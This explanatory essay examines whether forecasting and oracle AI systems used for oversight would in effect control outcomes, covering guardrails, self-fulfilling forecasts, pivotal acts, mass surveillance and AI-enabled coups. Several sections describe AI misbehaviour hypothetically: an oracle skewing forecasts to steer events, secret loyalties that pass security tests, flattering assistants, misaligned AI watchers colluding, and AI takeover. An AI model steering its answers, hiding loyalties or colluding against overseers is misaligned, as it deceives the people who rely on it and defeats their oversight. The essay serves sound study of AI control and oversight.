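# Whether predictive AI systems used for oversight would in effect control outcomes

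## What does it mean to say that a forecasting system controls outcomes?

A forecasting system estimates what will happen and leaves action to people or other machines. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on such systems to warn governments of danger, advise officials, or stop another AI's action when harm looks likely. Critics object that a system that can predict the consequences of each answer it could give decides what happens through the answer it gives, even if it looks obedient. The strength of this objection depends largely on what "control" means.

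Suppose an office monitors a truce between two armies. Every month it asks an AI how likely the truce is to collapse within ninety days and publishes the answer, which commanders on both sides read. If the forecast is 10 per cent, each side can leave its artillery in storage, but if it is 70 per cent, each has a reason to move its guns forward before the other does, and each can see the other doing so. The forecast may therefore determine whether the truce holds, even though the AI gives no orders.

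The office is imaginary, but forecasts of roughly this sort already reach people who can act on them. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed VIEWS, a machine-learning system that produces monthly forecasts of violent conflict up to three years ahead. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted it. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN programme's crisis-risk unit told the magazine that predictions of unrest, whether or not they are justified, will tempt some regimes to crack down before any unrest begins. AI may also come to monitor truces. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds include monitoring signed agreements among the tasks where AI could help mediators, provided that people keep the political judgement.

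### Systems that answer and do not act

A predictor is a system whose only output is an estimate of what is true or what will happen. The truce AI is a predictor if it returns only a percentage. An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, so it may also explain, recommend, or draft a ceasefire line for the mediators. An oversight system is an AI that watches people, organisations or other AIs, and either warns about or stops what it predicts will do harm. The truce AI becomes an oversight system once the office treats a high percentage as a warning.

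A guardrail is an oversight system that blocks an action when the predicted harm passes a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before any step with serious consequences like this one, a predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are.

Nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all of which fit the data equally well. One member is right, but no one can tell which. The average of their risk estimates will mislead if the right member is in a minority, but the highest estimate is never below the true risk. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method finds the theory with the highest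 product of plausibility and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate as an upper limit on the risk. The true risk stays under this limit if there is enough independent data and the true theory is among the candidates. The guardrail can then reject any action whose limit is too high.

Simpler guardrails already exist. The one in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, reads the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the agent's next proposed action, then labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is labeled unrelated or unsafe, it is blocked, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else. The explanation feeds into that next proposal, so the guardrail affects more than the action it blocks.

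The preference for systems that answer questions predates all of these designs. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. By 2008, people were reinventing the idea often enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, addressed *Dreams of Friendliness* to them. He objected that a system needs goals even to decide how to think and what to find out, so "just answering questions" already requires a powerful search for something. A reader commented that an oracle has a rather obvious way to act on the world, since it gives advice.

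*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) develops the idea into a detailed proposal. It reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that people with different values could agree on what makes an oracle safe. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, so they would disagree about what a safe one was, but they could all accept that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. An oracle that controls no machinery also has no physical means of escape, and its owners can add further limits, such as restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

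*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes how an oracle under those limits could still push human development in a certain direction through the content of its answers, and how people could come to depend on it so heavily that they would not dare turn it off.

More recent work still favours systems that answer questions over systems that act, but builds the precaution into training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attribute the danger to goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. Their design, Scientist AI, is meant to produce a predictor that does not acquire goals.

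### Influence, steering and control

A forecasting system influences an outcome if a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. Suppose an office publishes an AI's forecast that a truce has a 70 per cent chance of collapsing, and the truce then collapses. If the truce would have held had the forecast been 10 per cent, the AI influenced the outcome, whether or not 70 per cent was a fair reading of the evidence.

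Something can fully determine an outcome without being aimed at it. In January 2018, officials in Virginia resolved a tied race for a seat in the state's House of Delegates by drawing one of the candidates' names at random, as Euronews (2018) reported. The Republican won, and his party kept a 51–49 majority. If the Democrat's name had been drawn, the chamber would have split evenly. The draw determined whether one party controlled the chamber, but like a coin toss, it was not aimed at either result.

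A system steers when it chooses its answer because of the outcome the answer will bring about, which the coin does not do. If the evidence supports a 30 per cent risk of collapse and the AI reports 10 per cent because the lower number will keep the guns in storage, it is steering, even though most people would like the result.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test whether a system controls outcomes. The test is to change how the system's outputs affect the world, give the system that information, and see whether its outputs adapt. A firm that sets prices for profit passes because it will set new ones when its customers become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it will not adapt to a wider pipe. For a thermostat, the result depends on whether the test includes the process that created it. If someone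 alters the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat carries on as before and fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Testing a forecaster therefore means examining its training and the people in charge of that training, as well as the finished system.

The test needs some care with forecasts, because an honest forecaster that accounts for its readers' reactions will also change its number when their habits change. Such a change alone isn't steering. Better evidence would be a forecast that departs from the best estimate towards a particular result, or a pattern of favouring the same result when choosing between equally good estimates.

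Two other formal accounts help specify what a system might be steering. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a robot surgeon whose choices depend on whether the patient lives, and points out that this leaves open whether the robot's reason is the patient's life or death. Likewise, the truce office could learn that the AI picks its numbers with the truce in view without learning whether it picks them so that the truce will fail. *Agent Incentives* (2021) looks instead at what a system stands to gain. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if being able to use its decision to change that thing alone would make a difference to its score. A content recommender may have such an incentive over its users' opinions. The incentive describes what the highest-scoring behaviour would be, and an actual system may fall short of it.

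A forecasting system controls an outcome if it can steer events toward that outcome reliably, even when others are working toward a different one. Suppose a hardline faction wants to restart a war, so it shells a village and feeds false reports to the press, while a rival institute publishes a gloomier forecast than the AI's. If the AI's answers still keep the truce alive, this year and the next, then the AI controls whether the truce holds. Skewing one forecast and getting a quiet month would not be enough to count as control.

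### A strong claim and a conditional one

The strong form of the claim is that a good enough predictor always controls outcomes. On this view, the system predicts what each possible answer would lead to, and even staying silent has consequences. Whatever it does, it therefore selects one future over the others, having already predicted the consequences.

A 2022 forum post, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, describes a similar view about superintelligent systems in general. On that view, if an AI could predict people better than they can predict themselves and could bring about any outcome it wanted, any sense of control humans had would be an illusion. The author said they were confused about the question and also described an alternative, in which boxing, oracles or some similar limit keeps human decisions intact.

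According to the conditional claim, whether a predictor controls outcomes depends on four conditions. A comment under the 2022 post suggests this view, saying that a system might predict exactly what a person will decide and still not act to bring about a preferred result. Under the strong claim, the system's ability is enough to establish control, whereas the conditional claim also requires finding out how the system arrives at its answer and what people do with it.

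1. The answer affects the outcome. If neither commander reads the forecast, or both have already decided to fight, the number changes nothing.
2. More than one answer is open to the system. A rule that fixes a single number for given evidence leaves nothing to select. Room for selection can come from a vaguely worded question, from lax checks on accuracy, or from the existence of several self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts that are still correct after people have heard them and reacted.
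3. The system picks the answer for its effect. Rubi and Johannes, who wrote about oracles on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of a prediction into account when choosing the prediction, and "consequence-blind" if it does not.
4. People defer, and have no independent check. Deference means that people act on a system's answer without such a check on it.

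A forecasting system influences an outcome if its answer affects that outcome. To steer the outcome, the system must also be able to give more than one answer and choose one for its effect. This steering could be dependable enough to count as control if people defer to the system, but people with their own sources of information can notice a slanted forecast and ignore it.

The truce office defers to the AI if it sends observers wherever the AI indicates and has no field reports of its own to compare. This could easily happen, since Atalan and colleagues describe mediation teams as often small, short of time and short of secure analytical support. A check need not cover every answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and testing a random sample chosen after it has answered, so that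 it cannot treat the tested questions differently. This method suits a truce less well, because the office sees what happened after it published a number but not what would have happened after it published a different one.

Accuracy limits how well a system could steer outcomes through its forecasts, although a wildly wrong forecast can still influence events or even start a war. To steer, a system must predict well what would follow from each forecast it could publish. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 10 per cent leads to collapse 15 times in 100, and publishing 70 per cent leads to collapse 40 times in 100. A system that steers for peace and always identifies the better forecast reduces the risk to 15 per cent. Even perfect foresight could not reduce it further, because neither forecast removes the remaining danger. If the system identifies the better forecast only six times in ten,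 the risk is 25 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent if it chose at random.

Predicting the start of a new conflict is a simpler task, yet Scognamillo told The Economist that all the models appear unreliable at it. Another comment on the 2022 post suggests there may be a permanent limit, because chaos could put some human affairs beyond the control of any finite intelligence. Accuracy also matters indirectly, because a good record might help persuade an office to stop checking the system.

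Three replies to the critics recur. The first is that designers can separate prediction from choice. In their case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that forecasting consequences honestly is different from making predictions in order to influence what happens. The second is that the system's operator would hold the power, by deciding what to ask, who sees the answer and where to set the threshold. The third is that forecasts influence people less than the critics fear, and that a commander who reads "70 per cent" may well go on trusting his own scouts.

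## How might AI assistants be used to watch or dominate the world?

The office that monitors a truce asks one question about two armies. Writers on AI risk have described much larger arrangements, in which AI systems guard whole countries, look for dangerous AI projects, or help a few people take over a state. In most of them the AI not only answers questions but may also patch software, fly drones or shut computers down. Before any of this happens, a person or a system has to judge which activities are dangerous, and that judgement is a forecast. The scenarios differ in who gives the orders, who makes the forecasts, who could check them, and what the AI would be doing if it obeyed.

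### Defence that grows into dependence

In *Could a company overpower nations*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra starts from the fact that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers similarly have to use AI to find and patch them in time. If AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors may need AI to keep up. If drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, the police may need drones and AI surveillance too. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against the other armies' AI.

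This result can come about without anyone wanting it, because each step makes sense to the people taking it. Police chiefs, regulators and generals still give the orders, but they lose the ability to tell whether the system is right. For example, an auditor who uses AI because there are too many trades to read cannot read them all to check the AI.

Another company's AI could do some of the checking, as long as several companies have systems of similar ability. Cotra notes that the leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another, but thinks this could change quickly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and there might be no other system good enough to catch the leading system's mistakes or defend against it. People would then have to rely on the leading system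 to protect them from itself, as in Cotra's example of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Whom the AI obeyed would then matter a great deal. A police department's system could follow the department's orders, the law, or the company that trained it, and on most days nobody would notice which. Cotra warns that if the company had trained the system to put its chief executive first, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threaten the army.

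Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret retraining. An outside body would need to verify that companies did both. Selling a model widely would be of limited help in checking its forecasts, since copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal them.

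### One decisive act, or a shared process

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. Some people argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down other AGI projects by force, for example by destroying their hardware. Otherwise, they argue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everybody. People who discuss this plan call it a "pivotal act".

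Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts the danger but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a developer on the way to AGI will probably reach other surprising capabilities first, and can show them to neutral, influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the developer does not have to do everything alone at the last minute.

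Critch also thinks that planning the act does harm on its own. The project would have to hire people comfortable with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they might come to distrust each other too. Rival developers would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their safety, and race to build a powerful system first. If the project did build one, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

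In this scenario the leaders of one laboratory give the orders. Their AI would presumably help them judge which rival projects were close to causing a catastrophe and what attacking them would lead to, and no one outside the laboratory could check its answers. Critch considers it risky to have an AGI carry out such an intervention "or even prescribe" it, because the AGI could be deceptive or misaligned in ways its developers do not understand. An oracle that only recommended targets would raise the same worry.

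Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching a similar result through many institutions instead. The example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One state might design the devices while others install them, so the world would change piece by piece and no single group would appear to be taking over. Critch offers this as an illustration of the process, without insisting that the system would be enough.

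Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than forcible shutdown mainly because it was vaguer. Another reader asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher, since a false alarm would set off a weapon. A third suspected that any detector capable of this would be complicated enough for a clever AI to hack.

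These questions matter because the immune system can enforce limits with physical force. Twenty governments might build it together, but if all the emitters respond to one detector, they will all act on its mistakes. Separate detectors would let each government check the others, but a rogue AI could then look for the country with the weakest detector.

A critic in the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that an act cannot be judged apart from the years of preparation, which frighten other laboratories long before the act itself. This is a fair point about side effects, but it doesn't settle which approach is more feasible.

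### Universal surveillance

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that technical safety work has succeeded, at least in making AGI reliably follow its director's orders. The author expects progress to be gradual enough that a decisive act against rival projects would be risky or bloody, so the first groups with AGI may hesitate. More and more people would then command an AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could order it to hide, build up its abilities and attack, and whoever did so first would probably win.

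The author compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody attacked. The nuclear standoff is somewhat similar, and the world has survived it so far, but with only nine participants. One reader saw a contradiction, because if the first attack wins, a decisive act to stop other projects should also be feasible. The author conceded that the same capabilities would make both possible, but worried that ethical people would hold back from mass destruction while the worst actor went ahead.

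The post considers universal surveillance by a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs and their directors as one possible solution. A handful of directors would give the orders, and their systems would search the world's factories and data centres for signs of a hidden project and estimate which signs were serious. Directors who had trained their systems separately could compare warnings, but the billions of people under surveillance could not. The author hopes that encryption might preserve some privacy but does not know whether it could.

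The coalition could be unstable even if every AI obeyed its director. Suppose one director's AI, doing exactly what it was asked, reports a 60 per cent chance that another member is preparing to attack. If the director believes that whoever strikes first will win, the warning is a reason to strike, just as a pessimistic forecast gives the two commanders a reason to move their artillery.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made an earlier case for preventive monitoring that did not depend on AGI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn useful inventions and mixed ones, but it may draw one that lets almost anybody destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, so the state would have to stop these people while they were still preparing.

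Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes recordings of anything that looks suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

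This kind of forecasting is hard when the crime is rare. Suppose a city of ten million people contains ten plotters, and the system flags all ten, plus one in every 10,000 innocent people. Even with this low error rate, officers would face about a thousand innocent people as well as the plotters. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, which is about the ratio in this example.

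The officers provide a human check only on the recordings the software flags. If it consistently overlooked one kind of plot, or one group of people, they would have no recording to alert them.

Bostrom warns of serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government strong enough to impose it on unwilling states could fall to a bad ideology, with no rival left to show a better way. He counts protection from catastrophe as one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, but leaves the overall verdict open. He later told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

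Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a system with some of the same features. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers used with it. The system gathered data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, flagged people for things as ordinary as unusual electricity use, and prompted officers to investigate them. Some were detained. Because officials chose whom to suspect and police made the arrests, very crude prediction was enough to do great harm.

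### Assistants that watch each other

Other AIs might be able to check an AI's forecasts when people cannot. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, explored this idea in a 2021 short story about an AI assistant called Pepi. Pepi is a hand-sized disk that goes everywhere with its user, suggests what to eat, and handles emails and bank transfers on request. Its makers trained it to say things people like to hear, and nobody fully understands how it thinks. As people begin to suspect that Pepi has aims of its own, they add the Peeperi, thousands of separately trained AIs that watch Pepi and one another. A Peeper earns a reward for reporting bad behaviour only if other Peeperi report it too, without communicating with one another.

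In this world, users give the orders, and Pepi obeys because it can hardly pursue any other aim without being detected. But no human can tell whether the Peeperi are right. A report passes if other Peeperi agree with it, and still other AIs design the rewards.

The scheme works only if the watchers have different faults, which may be hard to arrange. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, said on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast that if a few companies each run a million copies of their smartest models, about ten "minds" will decide almost everything. Cotra raises a similar problem for armies, since developers are likely to train the American and Chinese military systems in broadly similar ways. If both systems turned out badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments even without sharing a goal.

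### Seizing power with obedient AI

Seizing a country by force has required help from many people. Soldiers have to block the roads and officials have to keep working, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take power, including in an established democracy.

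A head of government might replace soldiers and staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI project might build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every security test and then turn on the government once the army had deployed them. Or a few senior people might keep the most capable system for themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to become strong enough to seize power.

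In each case, the AI's obedience makes the coup possible. A human officer given the same order might refuse it, leak it or warn the other side. On this view, asking whether an obedient system secretly controls events draws attention away from the person giving the orders.

The argument also applies to systems that only forecast. Suppose two governments buy the same system, and it predicts that unrest is likely in a port city next month. One sends mediators and the other arrests the union leaders. Both received the same honest forecast, but they responded differently because they wanted different things. Making the system more accurate, or removing any goals from it, would only make it more useful to the second government. The owner also chooses the questions and the threshold for action.

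If this is right, the remedies have to restrain people. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

An owner who cannot check the forecasts depends on the system that makes them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to keep it under control at the same time, so the attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The commenter concedes that if an AI took over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

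Dependence on an AI could matter even if the AI never rebelled. A defence minister who has replaced experienced staff officers with AI might ask it which generals would resist a coup, then order the arrest of the four it names. One of the staff officers might have known that one of the four was harmless and that a fifth general was dangerous. The minister would still have the formal right to decide, but effective control over the decision may have passed to the AI.

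Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has imagined a peaceful takeover in which society relies on AI systems that it cannot really understand, and they "kind of accidentally take over the world" without ill will from anybody (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Cotra sees the beginnings of the problem inside the AI companies, whose safety plans give AI a growing role. Checking everything the AI does slows staff down, but if they stop checking, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, they "hand the AIs the power to take over".

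The reply is good, but it does not show that the AI would control the outcome. If the list of generals was the AI's honest best estimate, the minister chose the aim and the AI supplied information, some of it wrong. Owners probably keep the most power when they can see for themselves whether an order worked, as with an order to cut the electricity to a ministry. They keep much less when the order rests on a guess about how people will behave, and a coup involves many such guesses.

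### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 an American court considered who should decide how an obedient AI is used. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for compelling factories to meet national needs, if Anthropic refused.

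Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a national-security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

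The case supports the view that people hold the power, but it also shows that "the owner" can mean more than one party. The Pentagon wanted to decide what to ask Claude and what to do with the answers. Anthropic had trained Claude and could forbid some uses by contract. An "any lawful use" clause would remove Anthropic's ban and leave the law as the main limit on surveillance.

In November, people argued about AI that humans might obey voluntarily. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Litigation had also revealed an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Early proposals for oracle AI also involved keeping the system in a box, but its role was to answer questions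 rather than to rule.

The argument for handing decisions to AI is that it may make them better than people do. If statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, it becomes irrational, or even unethical, to overrule an AI that is better than anyone at preventing disasters. Mills quoted Amodei as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

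The comparison with cars is weaker for oversight than it looks. Cars make millions of trips, and anyone can count the crashes. A system that warns of wars or coups would have few cases to judge it by, and as with the truce, nobody would know what would have happened without the warning.

Other AI leaders objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be "okay" with one, and Altman called it a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on how society should adapt to AI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

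*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

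Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. All their companies are automating more complicated work, and Amodei's rivals could probably accept his main distinction, between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. A forecasting system used for oversight is hard to place in either category. Estimating the risk of an attack is a task with a clear end. But if a government detains people whenever the estimate passes a threshold, the estimate also determines what the government does, unless an official is free to disagree and has some independent reason to do so.

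## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

When a government detains people because a risk estimate has passed a threshold, the detentions change the risk. To be accurate, a published estimate must therefore account for how people will react to it. Economists and sociologists debated whether this was possible long before AI systems could make such forecasts.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it. He thought this ruled out economic forecasting with the tools of his day. Correcting the forecast for the reaction does not obviously help, since people will react to the corrected version too. One of Morgenstern's examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects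 Holmes in Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

Karl Popper, who doubted that social science could predict history, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the philosophers King and Mertens (2023) describe a long dispute, beginning with Popper and the sociologist Robert Merton, over whether this effect separates the social sciences from the natural ones.

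In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails. By contrast, he notes, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. In another of his examples, which resembles the truce, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

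Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that starts out false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) extends it to "false or arbitrary" beliefs. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have taken its place and created a different reality. The extension matters for the truce because a forecast there can be arbitrary without ever being false.

### Forecasts that stay correct once people hear them

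Two papers answered Morgenstern's doubt in 1954. Herbert Simon's dealt with election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true.

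Let p be the forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and let the reaction function f(p) be the chance of the event after the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point.

If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the risk jump, then f(p) = p for at least one forecast p. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no chance is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no chance is above 1. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a pencil, which cannot cross a square from its left edge to its right without touching the diagonal or leaving the paper. The 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which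 also covers several variables at once.

This proves that a correct forecast exists but gives little help in finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. The correct price forecast is different if suppliers only half believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

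The proof also leaves open how many correct forecasts there are.

### One truce, three correct forecasts

Suppose the two armies are more nervous than in the earlier example, and fear of collapse makes both sides arm. If the office announces no risk at all, the artillery stays in storage, though one truce in ten still fails for other reasons. If it announces certain collapse, the guns come forward and nine in ten fail. In between, the risk climbs slowly at first, faster once each commander starts to expect the other to move, and slowly again near the top. One formula with this shape is

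f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³)

which gives the following results.

| Forecast announced | Chance of collapse that follows |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% |

A forecast of 30 per cent is slightly too high, and one of 70 per cent is slightly too low. To find the forecasts that are exactly right, we can write p as 0.5 + u. The formula becomes f(p) = 0.5 + 1.2u − 1.6u³, and setting this equal to 0.5 + u gives 0.2u = 1.6u³. The solutions are u = 0 and u ≈ ±0.354, so the self-consistent forecasts are about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854.

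The middle value, 50 per cent, is unstable. If the office monitors many similar truces and, in each round, replaces its forecast with the collapse rate that the last forecast produced, a forecast of exactly 50 per cent stays there. A forecast that starts at 55 moves to 56, 57 and 59, reaches 79 after twelve rounds and keeps rising towards 85. One that starts at 45 falls to 21 in the same number of rounds. Forecasts that start near either outer value move towards it, so a forecast of 20 per cent moves to 18, then 17, and settles just below 15.

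An honest forecaster could therefore announce either a 15 or an 85 per cent chance of collapse, because the share of such truces that collapsed would roughly match whichever figure it announced. The evidence about the armies beforehand is the same in both cases, so the outcome of about seventy truces in every hundred depends on which forecast the office publishes.

Understanding this would not necessarily stop the commanders from acting on the forecast. Biggs argues that a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on a misunderstanding, as when depositors do not realise that their own withdrawals broke the bank. He contrasts this with driving in Britain, where drivers know that they keep left because everyone else does, but knowing this does not allow one driver to change sides. Similarly, a commander may know that the 85 per cent forecast is true only because both armies believe it, but he still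 has a reason to move his guns if he expects the other side to move theirs.

The result depends on how strongly people react. Several forecasts can be correct only if, over some range, the risk rises at least as fast as the forecast. In the middle of this curve, each extra point on the forecast adds 1.2 points of risk. If announcements could move the risk only between 20 and 80 per cent, along a curve of the same shape, each extra point would add at most 0.9 points, and 50 per cent would be the only correct forecast. So a forecast can strongly influence the outcome and still leave an accurate forecaster no choice about what to forecast. This limits the critics' argument, which is strongest for things like bank runs and arms races, where people react to each other as well as to the forecast.

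### Warnings that people heed

Merton mentions the opposite case in a footnote and calls it the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to take that road and fill it.

Palacio-Vera attributes the difference to the kind of people who hear the forecast. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. In the model, a large enough share of hermits keeps the outcome near one stable value. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible.

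How people respond to a forecast matters as much as who responds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two systems used in hospitals. One predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge, and its forecasts tend to be self-defeating because staff use them to follow up with those patients and prevent their return. The other predicts death, and its forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling because a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

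An oversight system that warns of danger is usually meant to make that danger less likely. Suppose that peacekeepers, rather than commanders, read the truce forecast and send more observers when the forecast risk of collapse is higher, so that announcing a risk of p produces an actual risk of f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecast were zero, 80 per cent of truces would collapse. But if the office announces 80 per cent, enough observers arrive to cut the risk to 32 per cent, and the forecast looks badly wrong. The only forecast that would remain accurate once announced is 50 per cent. Announcing 100 per cent would overstate the risk by 80 points, but for as long as the peacekeepers believed it, only 20 per cent of truces would collapse, 30 fewer in every hundred than under the accurate forecast.

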